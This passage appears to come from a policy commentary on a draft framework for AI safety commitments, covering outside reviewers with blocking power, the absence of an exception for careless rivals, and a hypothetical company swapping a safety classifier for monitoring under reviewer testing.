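Paragraph 7 is deliberately weaker than a full outcome-level rule. A hard limit on total risk would be better for the public if someone could measure that risk, but at present it would mostly give the company a reason to produce low estimates.

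Most of the draft depends on the reviewer. Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers are a reasonable start. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, and they should not be teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with AI developers. But Anthropic asks its reviewers only to comment, while the draft's reviewer could block a change. A company is unlikely to hand over that power without a law or an agreement that binds its rivals too. The draft also has no exception that lets a company relax its safeguards when rivals are careless. A company that adopted the draft alone would probably want one, with the minimum in paragraph 1 still in force so that its safeguards couldn't fall to the level of the worst competitor's.

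Under paragraph 4, the invented company would submit its monitoring system to the reviewer, who would test it alongside the classifier. The monitoring might work as well as the classifier for ordinary accounts but fail for customers whose conversations the company doesn't store. The company could then switch to monitoring for ordinary accounts but would have to keep the classifier for those customers.
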